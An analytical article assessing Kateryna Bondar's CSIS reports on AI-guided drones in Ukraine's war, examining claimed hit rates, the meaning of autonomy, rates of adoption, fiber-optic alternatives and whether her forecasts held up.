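# Kateryna Bondar's forecasts of AI-enabled autonomous warfare in Ukraine

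## Who is Kateryna Bondar, and what did her reports set out to measure?

Kateryna Bondar is a Ukrainian-American policy researcher who studies how armies use drones and artificial intelligence, especially in the war between Russia and Ukraine. She works at the Wadhwani AI Center of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and previously advised the Ukrainian government on defense and innovation. In reports and interviews from 2024 and 2025, she described how much Ukraine was using AI in the war and, less often, what she expected to come next.

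The war began with Russia's occupation of Ukrainian territory in 2014 and became a full-scale invasion in February 2022. Drones now account for much of the killing. In *Defining Autonomy*, a June 2026 CSIS brief, Bondar and her colleague Matt Mande estimated that drones carried out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. The typical drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers through goggles showing the view from its camera. At CSIS's May 2025 event *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, Bondar said it cost $200 to $1,000 and had a usual range of 5 to 15 kilometers. The pilot controls it over a radio link, which can be cut in the last few hundred meters by a hill or by electronic warfare, the jamming or faking of the radio and satellite signals on which a drone depends. Software that completes the strike without the pilot is an obvious remedy, and Bondar told the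 same audience that AI's main function on these drones was to overcome jamming.

### Career, access and leanings

Bondar came to the subject from government reform. According to CSIS, she holds two degrees in international relations from Taras Shevchenko National University of Kyiv and began her career as a financial control manager at Microsoft. From 2014 to 2018 she managed projects for the National Reforms Council under Ukraine's president and for a reform team at the Ministry of Finance. She then ran technical assistance projects inside the Ministry of Defence for the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers. She held a fellowship at Stanford University in 2019–2020, and her last job before CSIS was as a government adviser responsible for carrying out reforms in defense, finance and innovation.

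This history gives her access that few Washington analysts have, but it also puts her on Ukraine's side. Her first CSIS report ends by recommending that the United States help Ukraine in ways such as supplying computing infrastructure and including AI in foreign aid. Funding is a smaller issue. CSIS paid for her reports on Ukraine out of general funds, with no direct sponsor, but *How Ukraine's War is Reshaping C4ISR for the Modern Battlefield* (Bondar, 2025) appeared in a Dutch institute's series that Microsoft helped to fund. Microsoft is her former employer and hosts Ukrainian government data.

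Bondar's background as an adviser is probably less of a concern than it might be, because her main conclusion was that outsiders overrated Ukrainian technology, which a former adviser would naturally be inclined to oversell. She also criticized Kyiv bluntly, blaming the lack of an AI strategy partly on the inexperience of its political leadership. Her comparisons with Russia deserve more caution, because her conclusion in the spring of 2025 that Ukraine was still ahead matched her sympathies.

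Her series opened in November 2024 with CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, a survey of the ministries, agencies and programs behind military AI. The second report, CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, came out in March 2025 and contains most of her claims about weapons. *How and Why Ukraine's Military Is Going Digital*, published by CSIS in October 2025, covers an app that replaces soldiers' paper requests and an online marketplace where brigades order drones. Her 2026 work is mostly about other armies. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), published in April, examines Russia's drone industry, and *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026), published in October, describes what China's army takes from the war.

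Bondar told the journalist Scott Nover, in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that her March 2025 report aimed to "objectively evaluate the state of AI in the war." Her military contacts had been reading foreign articles about AI warfare and found them flattering but wrong. She recalled them saying, "Come on, we're so far from real killer robots and AI wars." On the day the report was released, however, Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025) led with the gains in drone effectiveness.

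### How she gathered her evidence

For the March 2025 report, Bondar drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. She organized the findings around three AI functions and illustrated them with eleven case studies. Five concern intelligence: the Ministry of Defence's software for analyzing drone footage, a German reconnaissance drone, a network of microphones that detects incoming drones and missiles, an app civilians use to report air threats, and Griselda, a program that extracts information from chat messages and intercepted calls. Two concern target recognition. The last four concern navigation, and range from $50–100 guidance modules for FPV drones to long-range drones that strike oil refineries inside Russia.

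Interviews were a sensible choice, since hardly anything about these systems was public and the people using them could say what worked. But in most of the cases, the person describing a product was also selling it. In the Griselda case study, for example, Bondar attributes to the company's founder an estimate that the software cuts the need for human labor by 99 percent. The executive summary presents the same figure as a finding, without attribution, so readers who stop there, as most do, will mistake a seller's estimate for a measurement.

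None of the eleven cases includes an independent trial. The closest is a demonstration of the V-BAT, a reconnaissance aircraft from the American firm Shield AI. In 2024 the aircraft first flew at a test range against seven powerful jammers running at once. Ukrainian forces then launched it from about 40 kilometers behind the front, sent it another 95 kilometers into contested territory, and used it to locate a Russian air defense battery for a rocket strike. The test was demanding and had a visible result, but it was a single mission that the manufacturer organized and its own engineers supported in the field. Even Bondar's figures for the hit rate (the share of strike missions that reach their target, which she calls the target engagement success rate) are based on agreement among interviewees, not on a published count.

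Secrecy also limited her evidence. In the November 2024 report, she warned that her overview of government projects had to stay general because so much of the information was classified. When she asked how operators stay in contact with the Lyutyi, a long-range drone, on its final approach, Ukrainian officials declined to explain, so she worked it out from what an industry representative and a drone operator told her. Her evidence is therefore likely to be strongest on low-cost front-line equipment, where many firms compete and talk, and weakest on the intelligence services' programs. The October 2025 report has a related weakness, because all its evidence comes from the armed forces, the ministry and the procurement agency, and so largely from the people whose reforms she was assessing.

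In June 2025 another Washington research group, the Institute for the Study of War, published *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, which reached much the same general view as Bondar's. It concluded that drones with machine vision still could not tell targets apart on their own and relied on people to do so.

### Uncrewed, partly autonomous, autonomous

Much of the exaggeration Bondar complained of comes from using these words interchangeably. An uncrewed weapon has nobody aboard, but a pilot in a cellar ten kilometers away may still fly it, aim it and decide to fire.

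War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* defines autonomy in its simplest sense as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. By that definition, a drone that holds its own altitude has a little autonomy. Bondar adopted the US military's stricter definition, which requires a system to reach its goals independently, or with minimal supervision, in complex and unpredictable surroundings. She also distinguishes automated machines, which execute steps that people programmed, from autonomous ones, which determine their own steps to the goal.

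Partial autonomy covers most of what she found in Ukraine. Here the machine performs some functions itself, such as navigation, while a person still decides whom or what to strike. Two functions come up constantly:

- *Automatic target recognition* is software that detects, classifies and tracks objects in a drone's camera image.
- *Last-mile guidance* is software that flies the drone over its final approach after a person has chosen the target.

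Ukrainian firms sell both functions as add-on modules, usually smaller than a bar of soap, that contain a chip, software and sometimes a camera. An FPV drone with either function is an AI-guided drone, though it may still need a pilot for nearly the whole flight.

Under US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, a weapon counts as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets with no more help from a person. The definition depends on whether a person or the weapon selects the target, regardless of the weapon's range or sophistication. A stationary gun that selects its own targets could therefore qualify, while a drone that flies a thousand kilometers on its own to coordinates entered by a planner does not.

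"Human in the loop" normally means that a person must approve each strike. Bondar also uses it for cases where a person can only override the machine, so the weapon goes ahead unless someone intervenes in time. By "swarm", she means a group of drones that communicate, decide and adjust together, which excludes fifty drones flown by fifty separate pilots.

Ukraine had no definition of autonomy or autonomous weapons in law or policy when Bondar wrote the March 2025 report. She found that Ukrainian sources often used "autonomous" for anything uncrewed, or for a platform with basic navigation or targeting aids. A Ukrainian announcement about autonomous systems might therefore refer to remote-controlled ones. This is partly why she chose a broad concept of autonomy for her study. Bondar and others have also challenged the American definition. In *Defining Autonomy*, she and Mande argue that it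 should cover the command software that assigns targets to drones as well as the drone or munition that strikes. The proposal is reasonable, but most of the statements examined here were made more than a year before it and assume the narrower meaning.

An attack near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, shows why the distinctions matter. On 20 December 2024 a spokesman for the Khartiia Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard said on national television that the brigade had attacked Russian positions with machines instead of infantry. The Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones* reported that he spoke of "dozens of units of robotic and unmanned equipment", including exploding FPV drones and ground vehicles with machine guns, with surveillance drones in support. He did not give the date of the attack, and the Institute for the Study of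 War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment* (2024) noted that he had not identified the Russian positions either. The early record therefore relied on a spokesman for one side.

Bondar called the assault the first fully unmanned operation and treated it as a step in Ukraine's plans. She also noted that people steered the machines by remote control, a detail many retellings omit. By her own definitions, the assault was entirely uncrewed but hardly autonomous. In *Inside the first ever all-drone assault by Ukraine*, an account from the newsletter The Counteroffensive that the Kyiv Independent (2025) republished, a participant said that infantry rushed in to secure the position as soon as the ground robots had cleared it. One robot got stuck in the mud, and the Ukrainians later recovered it.

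### The picture she started from

In November 2024 Bondar described military AI in Ukraine as experimental and used mostly in support roles. It helped people sift intelligence, navigate without satellites, clear mines, train soldiers and assess damage. Many systems were in trials at the front, but AI was not systematically replacing people in any combat role, and no system operated fully autonomously.

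The institutions had developed in a similarly improvised way. Volunteers from the software industry began building Delta, a digital battlefield map, in 2016, and the Ministry of Defence took it over only in 2023. Dzvin, an official competitor, failed because of bureaucracy and corruption. After 2022 the government caught up by buying from private firms and funding them. It created a separate branch of the military for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces, and a grant program called Brave1, which had made 299 awards worth $6.5 million in total by September 2024. The average award was about $22,000, enough to help a start-up build a prototype but little more. By Bondar's count, the number of private companies developing military AI rose from about two dozen in early 2022 to over a thousand in 2024. The Ministry of Digital Transformation, which handles AI policy, had said it did not intend to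 regulate AI in defense.

Ukraine lacked a long-term strategy for AI in defense. Bondar wrote that the country had no unified vision for using it and that the government was pursuing immediate, tactical fixes.

Four months later, in the March 2025 report, she wrote that the military and the defense industry did share a vision, which was to replace soldiers in direct combat with autonomous machines while people still made the decision to strike. Nobody had written it into a strategy, but officers and manufacturers kept repeating it to her, and she found that it already influenced what commanders bought. This need not contradict her earlier report, because people can share a goal without having a plan that sets a budget and an order of priorities. They wanted machines to do the fighting because Russia has far more soldiers, and because people tire, freeze and break down under stress. Ukrainian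 forces intended to reach the goal in stages, first linking drones and artillery under a single command system and then testing operations with machines alone, as at Lyptsi.

Ukrainian officials held this aim, and Bondar reported it. She clearly sympathized with it, calling it an "existential necessity", but she did not predict that they would achieve it, or by when.

### Why her statements are hard to score

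Bondar mainly described the present. She mentioned the future only in passing and hardly ever gave dates. The March 2025 report ends on a technology road map that "one day might yield fully autonomous warfare", with people still involved in the critical judgments. No event could prove that sentence wrong. When Nover asked about the near future, she said she expected machines to take over more functions with humans still in the loop, and aerial and ground robots to start making decisions together. She called this "the nearest future", which could mean one year or five. Later events can show whether she was right about the direction of change, but not much about its speed.

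She attached no probabilities either, so her forecasts can't be checked the way a set of 70 percent predictions can, by counting how many come true. "Might" could mean 10 percent or 60, and two readers can reach opposite conclusions about how confident she was.

Some of the forecasts in Bondar's reports are other people's. Companies told her what they would "soon" release and officers told her what they wanted, and these statements appear close to her own. The clearest deadline in the two early reports came from her interviewees. In November 2024 she wrote that most of the industry representatives and brigade commanders she had interviewed expected a shift to "semi-autonomous" systems "in a year or two", with the human role reduced to confirming a strike. Bondar reported this timetable without endorsing it, and added that Ukraine might not have the luxury of waiting that long. Taken literally,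 the two years ended in November 2026.

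## How does AI guide a drone to its target, and does it raise the hit rate?

Bondar's forecasts lack dates and probabilities, but she quantifies her central claim about the present. In her March 2025 report for CSIS, she wrote that guidance software raises the hit rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Whether that is plausible depends on why piloted drones miss and how many of those causes the software can remove.

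### Why piloted drones miss

FPV drones are hard to fly. A consumer camera drone such as the Mavic stabilizes itself, but an FPV pilot controls tilt, turn and throttle by hand, often while tired, cold or under threat of attack. Front-line operators told Bondar that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time, or two to five times as often.

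Jamming is often worst close to the target. Russian units surround valuable equipment with portable jammers that drown out radio signals within roughly 200 to 300 meters, and larger systems cover much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers add to the problem, according to Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded the Unmanned Systems Forces when Bondar was writing. Hills and buildings can block the signal too.

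Moving targets are even harder to hit. A truck driving away from the drone gives the pilot time to correct, but one coming head-on closes the distance quickly, and one crossing the drone's path forces the pilot to keep realigning. Bondar also lists signal delays of two to three seconds, in which a truck at 60 kilometers per hour travels 33 to 50 meters. Delays that long can hardly be normal, since nobody could fly a whole mission by hand with them, but a much shorter delay is enough to make an attack on a moving vehicle fail.

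### One strike, step by step

Manufacturers described the VGI-9 to Bondar as one of the most widely used targeting systems. The pilot flies the drone to the target area by hand, watching the video feed and the signal quality. If jamming starts to break the link on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode that holds altitude, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed area. The pilot then searches for a target, confirms it by eye and activates the lock.

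Once the pilot locks on to a target, the software flies the drone. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that Yaroslav Azhnyuk founded in 2023, showed Bondar how this looks on the pilot's screen. The pilot found a moving truck in an enlarged part of the picture and flipped one switch, and a red square appeared around the truck. One algorithm followed the truck from frame to frame while another steered the drone toward it, and a neural network kept refining the truck's outline. This kind of software can track an object without identifying it, so the drone will fly into whatever the pilot locks on to, even a haystack.

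Because the camera and computer are on board, the drone no longer needs its radio link for the final approach. A VGI-9 pilot can still make small corrections while the link works, but if it fails, the drone continues toward the target and nobody can call it off.

Breaking Defense, which interviewed Bondar, reported that this autonomous part of the flight covers the last 100 to 1,000 meters. A drone that locks on at 500 meters is still outside the range of a portable jammer and can cross the jammed zone by itself. If it locks on at 100 meters, the pilot has already had to steer it through most of that zone, so the software can improve its aim but offers little protection against jamming.

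### What recognition software adds

Automatic target recognition takes over part of the search by marking and labeling possible targets. According to Bondar, developers had extended its range from 300 meters to an average of 1 kilometer in combat, and to 2 kilometers in the best conditions. *Found It, Hit It*, by Kuzakov and Martyshchenko for Radio Svoboda, quotes one person who was delighted that the software could mark a target a kilometer away that the pilot might not even see. Soldiers of the Khartiia Brigade gave a similar account in March 2026, according to LB.ua's *Development Can No Longer Be Stopped* (2026). They said AI on their Bumblebee drones, made by Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, could distinguish a particular target, lock on and guide the drone to a hit, even under jamming.

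Earlier detection lets the drone lock onto its target earlier, with more distance to spare outside the jammer's range. It also adds a new source of error, because the software can misjudge what it has found. ZIR, a Ukrainian recognition module, has categories for civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks and artillery. Even a correct label is not enough to justify a strike, and at this stage a person still has to judge whether one is justified.

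The guidance software has to run on a computer cheap enough to destroy with the drone. Video arrives at 30 or more frames per second, each with up to millions of pixels, and an inexpensive chip cannot run a large model at that speed. A small model trained to recognize a few kinds of object from one kind of drone needs far less computation, and engineers can retrain it quickly. But it may perform badly as soon as the scene differs from its training data.

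The Avengers team, which builds video analysis software for Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, ran into this problem in 2022. It first trained models on footage from fixed cameras along major roads. These models were useful while Russian columns were driving through the country, but lost much of their value once Russian forces left the north and the fighting settled into a more conventional front. The team then had to work with drone footage, in which the same vehicles appeared at different angles, sizes and resolutions. It found that several specialized models were more accurate than one comprehensive model.

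Developers therefore tend to retrain a free, open-source vision model on footage from the war. Bondar told Breaking Defense that the data often had to match a particular sector of the front, type of drone and even camera. The ministry set common rules for labeling the footage. It also keeps a separate test set, which includes tanks in different colors, in bushes and under anti-drone nets, to help catch models that have only learned what the training examples looked like. Companies train their models on government computers and take away only the finished software, which goes onto drones in encrypted form. ZIR's developers trained their software on open sources instead of this secret data.

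### The Fourth Law's road map

Last-mile guidance was the first of five functions that The Fourth Law planned to develop, and Bondar regarded its approach as typical of Ukrainian companies. The stages were:

1. Last-mile guidance, already in serial production in early 2025 as a module costing $50 to $100.
2. Bombing, in which the software flies the approach and releases a bomb, and the pilot then brings the drone home.
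3. Automatic targeting, in which neural networks find and track targets.
4. Navigation without satellite signals, using stored maps and onboard sensors.
5. Automatic takeoff and landing, so that a drone waiting in front of a trench could launch itself at an incoming enemy drone.

The company hoped that, with the first three in place, a pilot would only have to launch the drone and mark a point on the map. The order also let the company sell the early functions while it worked on the later ones. The road map was partly a pitch to investors. In Defence Connect's *The Fourth Law announces successful results with FPV drone final approach autonomy*, Azhnyuk thanked the company's backers and said it would need far more resources.

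Progress has been uneven. According to the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor, the company announced its guidance module as TFL-1 in July 2025 and launched a bombing module, TFL-2, the same year, but was still working on recognition. The company had told Bondar that it would soon offer last-mile guidance for fixed-wing drones, which fly farther than quadcopters, but Aeronaut Media reported that it had built TFL-1 specifically for quadcopters and could not yet adapt it to fixed-wing aircraft. Meanwhile the plan had grown, and the version UNITED24 Media described ended with swarming and automatic takeoff and landing. In July 2026 DroneXL (2026) still placed the company's guidance at Level 1, where a person picks every target, and stressed that this was far from a drone that searches and attacks by itself.

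### What the numbers imply

If every drone has the same chance of hitting, the average number of drones per hit is one divided by the hit rate. A rate of 70 to 80 percent means about 1.3 to 1.4 drones per hit. The gain from AI guidance depends heavily on which piloted missions it is compared with.

| Piloted missions, by Bondar's figures | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Gain if AI guidance reaches 70–80% |
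|---|---|---|---|
| Her headline baseline | 10–20% | 5–10 | 3.5 to 8 times |
| Most small, cheap FPV drones | 10–15% | 6.7–10 | 4.7 to 8 times |
| Highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | 2–3.3 | 1.4 to 2.7 times |

Bondar also wrote that crews could often use one or two drones for a task that had taken eight or nine. That is consistent with her percentages, since one hit per eight or nine drones is a rate of 11 to 12.5 percent. Her statement that guidance makes a strike "three to four times" more likely to succeed is harder to reconcile with them. It fits a baseline of 20 percent, but with a baseline of 10 percent the gain would be seven- or eightfold.

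Skilled pilots gained much less from guidance, which suggests that it largely substitutes for skill. Bondar heard that training on the autonomous functions took between 30 minutes and a day, which is consistent with this. An army losing experienced pilots faster than it can train new ones would value such guidance even if its best crews gained little.

Averages understate the benefit to a commander who needs to be fairly sure of a hit. For a 90 percent chance of at least one hit, a crew would need 11 to 22 drones at the piloted rate and only two at the AI-guided rate. These figures assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, but the fog or jamming that defeats one drone may well defeat the next.

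If half of Ukraine's new drones had AI guidance and each guided drone were three to four times as likely to hit, the same total number of drones would score 2 to 2.5 times as many hits. Guiding every drone would at most quadruple hits. Breaking Defense's calculation that guiding half of the new drones would "easily" raise the country's killing power twelvefold is therefore too high.

Still, guidance can be worth buying at a much lower hit rate than the 70 to 80 percent Bondar reported. A $100 module adds a fifth to the price of a $500 drone, so it pays for itself once the hit rate rises by more than a fifth, leaving aside any other upgrades. The smallest gain in the table is twice that. Ukraine's decision to buy such drones is therefore weak evidence for her figure.

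### How good is the evidence?

The interviewees who agreed on Bondar's figures came from several military organizations and companies. Their agreement is better evidence than one manufacturer's word, but they may not have arrived at the numbers independently. In December 2024, three months before her report, DroneXL (2024) claimed hit rates above 80 percent for AI-guided drones without giving data. The same article quoted an engineer from The Fourth Law and said that new operators needed only 30 minutes of instruction. Similar numbers were evidently circulating in a small industry before Bondar published hers.

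Her figures also do not separate results by target, weather or pilot, which matters because units may have saved scarce modules for their best crews or most promising targets. Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, whose 58th Brigade had used TFL-1 since March 2025, called it effective and said it was most useful in "special missions". He gave no figures, and his praise appeared in Startup Reporter's *The Fourth Law Raises Funding* as part of the company's funding news.

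It is also unclear whether the interviewees' figure of 70 to 80 percent counts hits per launch or hits per target lock. Last-mile guidance can help only a drone that gets close enough for the pilot to choose a target. If a third of drones crash, lose their link or find nothing to attack before that point, even perfect guidance would produce a hit rate of only 67 percent per launch. A rate of 70 to 80 percent per launch is possible if nearly all piloted drones fail in the last few hundred meters, and the cruise mode may save some that would otherwise fail earlier. But the figure is easier to believe as hits per lock, and in that case comparing it with the 10 to 20 percent of piloted missions that succeed exaggerates the gain.

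Later figures suggest a smaller improvement. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026), an article in Small Wars Journal, reports that Ukrainian sources typically put the effectiveness of FPV drones at 20 to 50 percent. That range is an imperfect baseline because it does not separate piloted drones from AI-guided ones. If piloted drones did that well, a rate of 70 to 80 percent with AI guidance would be an improvement of only 1.4 to 4 times. Smith (2026) reports a similar claim in *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone*. The two companies, which had a strong incentive to choose a high number, said their drone with TFL-1 was two to four times more effective.

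One small test supports Bondar's upper figure. In November 2025 RBC-Ukraine, citing the French newspaper Le Monde, reported that the first ten TFL-1 launches all hit their targets. A soldier involved in the trials said the module could track a moving target from 400 meters. Ten hits in a row would happen about once in a thousand tries if the true hit rate were 50 percent, and about once in eighteen if it were 75 percent. So the module probably worked well in that test, but ten launches cannot establish how it performs over months of fighting, against different targets and in bad weather. On this evidence, a hit rate of 70 percent or more is believable once a drone has locked on to a clearly visible target. Over all missions, a two- to fourfold gain for ordinary crews seems a safer estimate than an eightfold one.

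A drone may also hit its target without disabling it. Bondar's interviewees expected a guided drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", which usually means hitting the tank but not necessarily its weakest point. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* cites data from Ukrainian special operators showing that disabling one heavily protected armored vehicle took an average of 10 to 15 FPV drones. At hit rates of 20 to 50 percent, that implies roughly two to seven hits per vehicle. If guided drones needed as many hits, a crew with a 75 percent hit rate would still use between three and ten drones per vehicle, more than the "one or two" in Bondar's report.

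### Decoys and bad weather

Camera-based guidance can fail when the camera can't see clearly. Bondar writes that fog, rain, snow and darkness weaken both ordinary and infrared sensors, and that dense urban areas make recognition software less reliable. Icing and cold can also affect the aircraft. In fog, the software may get a drone past a jammer but still be unable to lock on to a target. The hit rate probably varies a good deal with the season.

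With last-mile guidance alone, a decoy such as an inflatable tank has to fool the pilot, and the software will then steer the drone into it accurately. A careless count might record the strike as a hit. With automatic target recognition, the decoy can fool the software directly. The executive summary of the CSIS report says AI counters decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, while the main text lists them among the chief obstacles for both algorithms and people. Both can be true at different times, because when the enemy changes its methods, the software is vulnerable until developers retrain their models.

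Russian forces were still trying to exploit this weakness in late 2026. *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins* (2026), a November report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, describes false firing positions that Russian forces had set up with dummies in occupied territory to distract drones with machine vision. They evidently considered the drones dangerous enough to justify the effort, though we can't infer from the use of dummies how many drones were fooled.

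## Did Ukraine adopt AI-guided drones as fast as she expected?

Bondar reported in March 2025 that Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, equal to about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones the country built that year. She told Breaking Defense that the true total might be much higher, because the 10,000 included only drones that definitely had AI guidance. But other evidence also suggests that adoption started small. In *Ukraine Rolls Out Dozens of AI Systems to Help Its Drones*, Hunder (2024) described dozens of Ukrainian-made systems already in use and quoted the analyst Samuel Bendett, who saw only "small scale application".

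In the same interview, Bondar estimated that the Ukrainian military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. The figure does not appear in her report, and Breaking Defense noted that Ukraine had not published a target. She was estimating the military's goal, so a shortfall would not prove that she had misread it. Her estimate is still the closest thing in her work to a forecast with a number and a date, and it implied a hundredfold increase in the share of AI-guided drones within a year.

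### What Ukraine bought

Total drone output grew about as much as she expected. In May 2025 she said Ukraine would produce "up to 5 million" drones that year. The Defense Ministry later put the total at more than 4 million, according to *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units* (Wall, 2026), and Army Technology (2026) gave a range of 4 to 5 million. A much lower total would also have fit "up to 5 million", but production did roughly double.

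No public figure establishes how many of those drones had AI guidance. UNN's *3 million FPV drones delivered to the Defense Forces in 2025* (2025) quotes Denys Shmyhal, then defense minister, who gave a total of 3 million FPV drones without saying how many were AI-guided. Half of that total would be 1.5 million.

The timing makes such a number unlikely. In early June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither side was using drones with AI or machine learning at scale. If Ukraine bought drones at an even pace and hardly any had AI guidance before June, about 86 percent of those it bought in the remaining seven months would have needed it to bring the share for the whole year to half. Yet the Ukrainian manufacturer Vyriy and The Fourth Law announced mass production of an FPV drone with the TFL-1 guidance module only in mid-September. Hubina (2025) reported in *Two Ukrainian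 companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* that The Fourth Law had until then supplied modules to "a number of combat brigades", which sounds more like an early rollout than half an army's supply.

Strike counts offer rough support for the same conclusion. At the midpoints of Bondar's ranges, piloted drones hit 15 percent of the time and AI-guided ones 75 percent, so 3 million FPV drones would score 1.35 million hits if half had AI guidance. Ukraine claimed 819,737 strikes in 2025 by drones of all kinds, according to Army Technology. The gap cannot give the actual share of AI-guided drones, because units had probably not flown every drone they received and some hits go unrecorded. But it is hard to reconcile with half the drones having AI guidance and achieving the hit rates Bondar reported.

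The picture changed in 2026:

| Year | AI-guided drones on record | All drones |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10,000 on order | Nearly 2 million built |
| 2025 | No published total | More than 4 million built, 3 million FPVs supplied |
| 2026 | 50,000 Shrike FPVs in delivery from July; most of more than 10,000 Hornets used in three months | More than 7 million planned |

The Shrike is a Ukrainian FPV drone made by SkyFall, with a guidance system from the Swiss-American firm Auterion. Rozouvan (2026), in *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine*, reported that deliveries had begun and that Germany was paying for them. Chiu (2026), in *Germany Finances 50,000 US-Ukrainian FPV Drones for Ukraine*, gave the reported price as €90 million. That is €1,800 for each of the 50,000 drones, well above the $200 to $1,000 Bondar gave for an ordinary FPV, although the contract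 may cover more than the aircraft.

The Hornet is an American fixed-wing attack drone with a range of more than 200 kilometers. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defense source who said that most Hornet strikes that summer had used AI guidance and targeting. If the source is right, the number of AI-guided Hornets Ukraine used in those three months was probably more than half the number of AI-guided drones of all types it had ordered in 2024.

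The Shrikes and Hornets together make up less than 1 percent of the drones Ukraine planned to build in 2026. This is a minimum, because it leaves out the modules that Ukrainian firms sell to dozens of drone makers. Axe (2026) wrote in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that FPV drones began to get AI targeting on a large scale in 2025 and that longer-range strike drones followed in 2026. Axe doesn't give a share either, but adoption is clearly growing, as Bondar expected.

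The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine may well be able to work out the answer. Since March 2026 it has ranked drones using combat data from Delta and other systems, and the General Staff draws up its purchase list from that ranking and from units' requests. But the ministry's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026), which covers the first half of the year, divides FPV drones only into radio-controlled and fiber-optic ones, without counting AI-guided ones separately.

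### What reaching half would have achieved

Guidance alone could not have produced the twelvefold gain in killing power that Breaking Defense predicted. Even if it raised the hit rate fivefold, from 15 to 75 percent, equipping half the drones would raise the average only about threefold:

- At 0.5 percent AI-guided, the average hit rate is 0.995 × 15 + 0.005 × 75 = 15.3 percent.
- At 50 percent AI-guided, it is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 75 = 45 percent.

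Ukraine would also have needed about four times as many drones, or roughly 8 million, to get twelve times as many hits. With the roughly 4 million it built in 2025, it would have gotten about six times as many, and half of that increase would have come from building more drones.

The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) put the industry's capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year. Capacity is what factories could build with enough money and parts, but the plan for 2026 was closer to 7 million drones of all types.

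### Fiber-optic cable, the simpler answer to jamming

The Fourth Law says its guidance modules raise an FPV drone's success rate two to four times and add 10 percent to its cost, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine’s The Fourth Law Secures Investment From Axon to Scale Drone AI*. If so, the army should have put them on every radio-controlled drone it could. It had not done this by late 2025, which suggests that production was still limited, procurement was slow, or the modules worked less well at the front than the company claimed.

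Some evidence supports the last explanation. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine-vision drones for almost two years said in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw". The manufacturer said Ukrainian forces struggled to bring quadcopters within range of a target, and the drones had trouble homing in on moving targets. FPV cameras could not recognize targets at 500 meters, half the average range that Bondar had reported two months earlier. One manufacturer's experience is not conclusive, but developers had more reason to hide such problems than to admit them.

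Meanwhile, both armies had found another way around jamming. A fiber-optic drone unwinds a thin cable as it flies, and the cable carries the pilot's commands and the video, so there is no radio signal to jam and the drone doesn't need software to recognize its target. At the May 2025 event, Bondar called it the "much simpler solution" and said it gave a better picture than any wireless link. Manufacturers claimed ranges of up to 40 or 50 kilometers, but the weight of the cable reduces the amount of explosives the drone can carry.

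The institute concluded that both sides had struggled with machine-learning drones in 2024 and early 2025 and had turned to fiber-optic drones instead. Russia was the first to use fiber-optic drones in large numbers, and Ukraine was racing to catch up. The institute expected AI-guided drones to be used for particular jobs, such as hitting armored vehicles, before they could replace most ordinary FPVs.

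This assessment supports Bondar's cautious view but is not fully independent of it. The institute cited her March report among its sources when it stated that neither side was using such drones at scale. The manufacturer's complaints are better evidence because they did not come from her.

Fiber-optic drones were still important in 2026. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) put them at 32 percent of Ukrainian drones, without giving a source. The defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, named them among the types whose supply was growing, according to *Pace of drone supplies to Ukraine’s Armed Forces has increased significantly* (2026). World prices for optical fiber rose so quickly that the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine introduced a way to adjust the value of contracts. More expensive cable strengthens the case for AI guidance, but the army was using both in June 2026, according to the Council on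 Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*.

### The "glass ceiling"

At the end of the May 2025 event, the moderator asked where Ukraine and Russia would be with military AI if the war, or the research it inspired, went on for another five years. Bondar said her view might be unpopular. She thought Ukraine's start-ups, which had built their AI mostly from open-source technology, had reached a "glass ceiling". A major advance would take far more investment in research, so Ukraine's future in AI would depend on funding and the government's commitment. The moderator suggested that progress in commercial technology could also help the start-ups get past this limit, and she agreed.

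The forecast is therefore conditional and hard to refute. A breakthrough by a well-funded company or one based on better open-source models would fit it. Only a breakthrough by Ukrainian firms without such funding or models would count clearly against it.

Events in 2026 mostly fit her forecast. Foreign companies supplied the AI for both the Hornet and the largest known order of AI-guided FPVs. The American company Perennial Autonomy developed the Hornet's AI in-house, and the drone can detect and track targets as well as steer into them. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded the company, which some reports call Swift Beat and which also makes the Bumblebee. The FPVs in the order use Auterion's system, which workers in Germany install.

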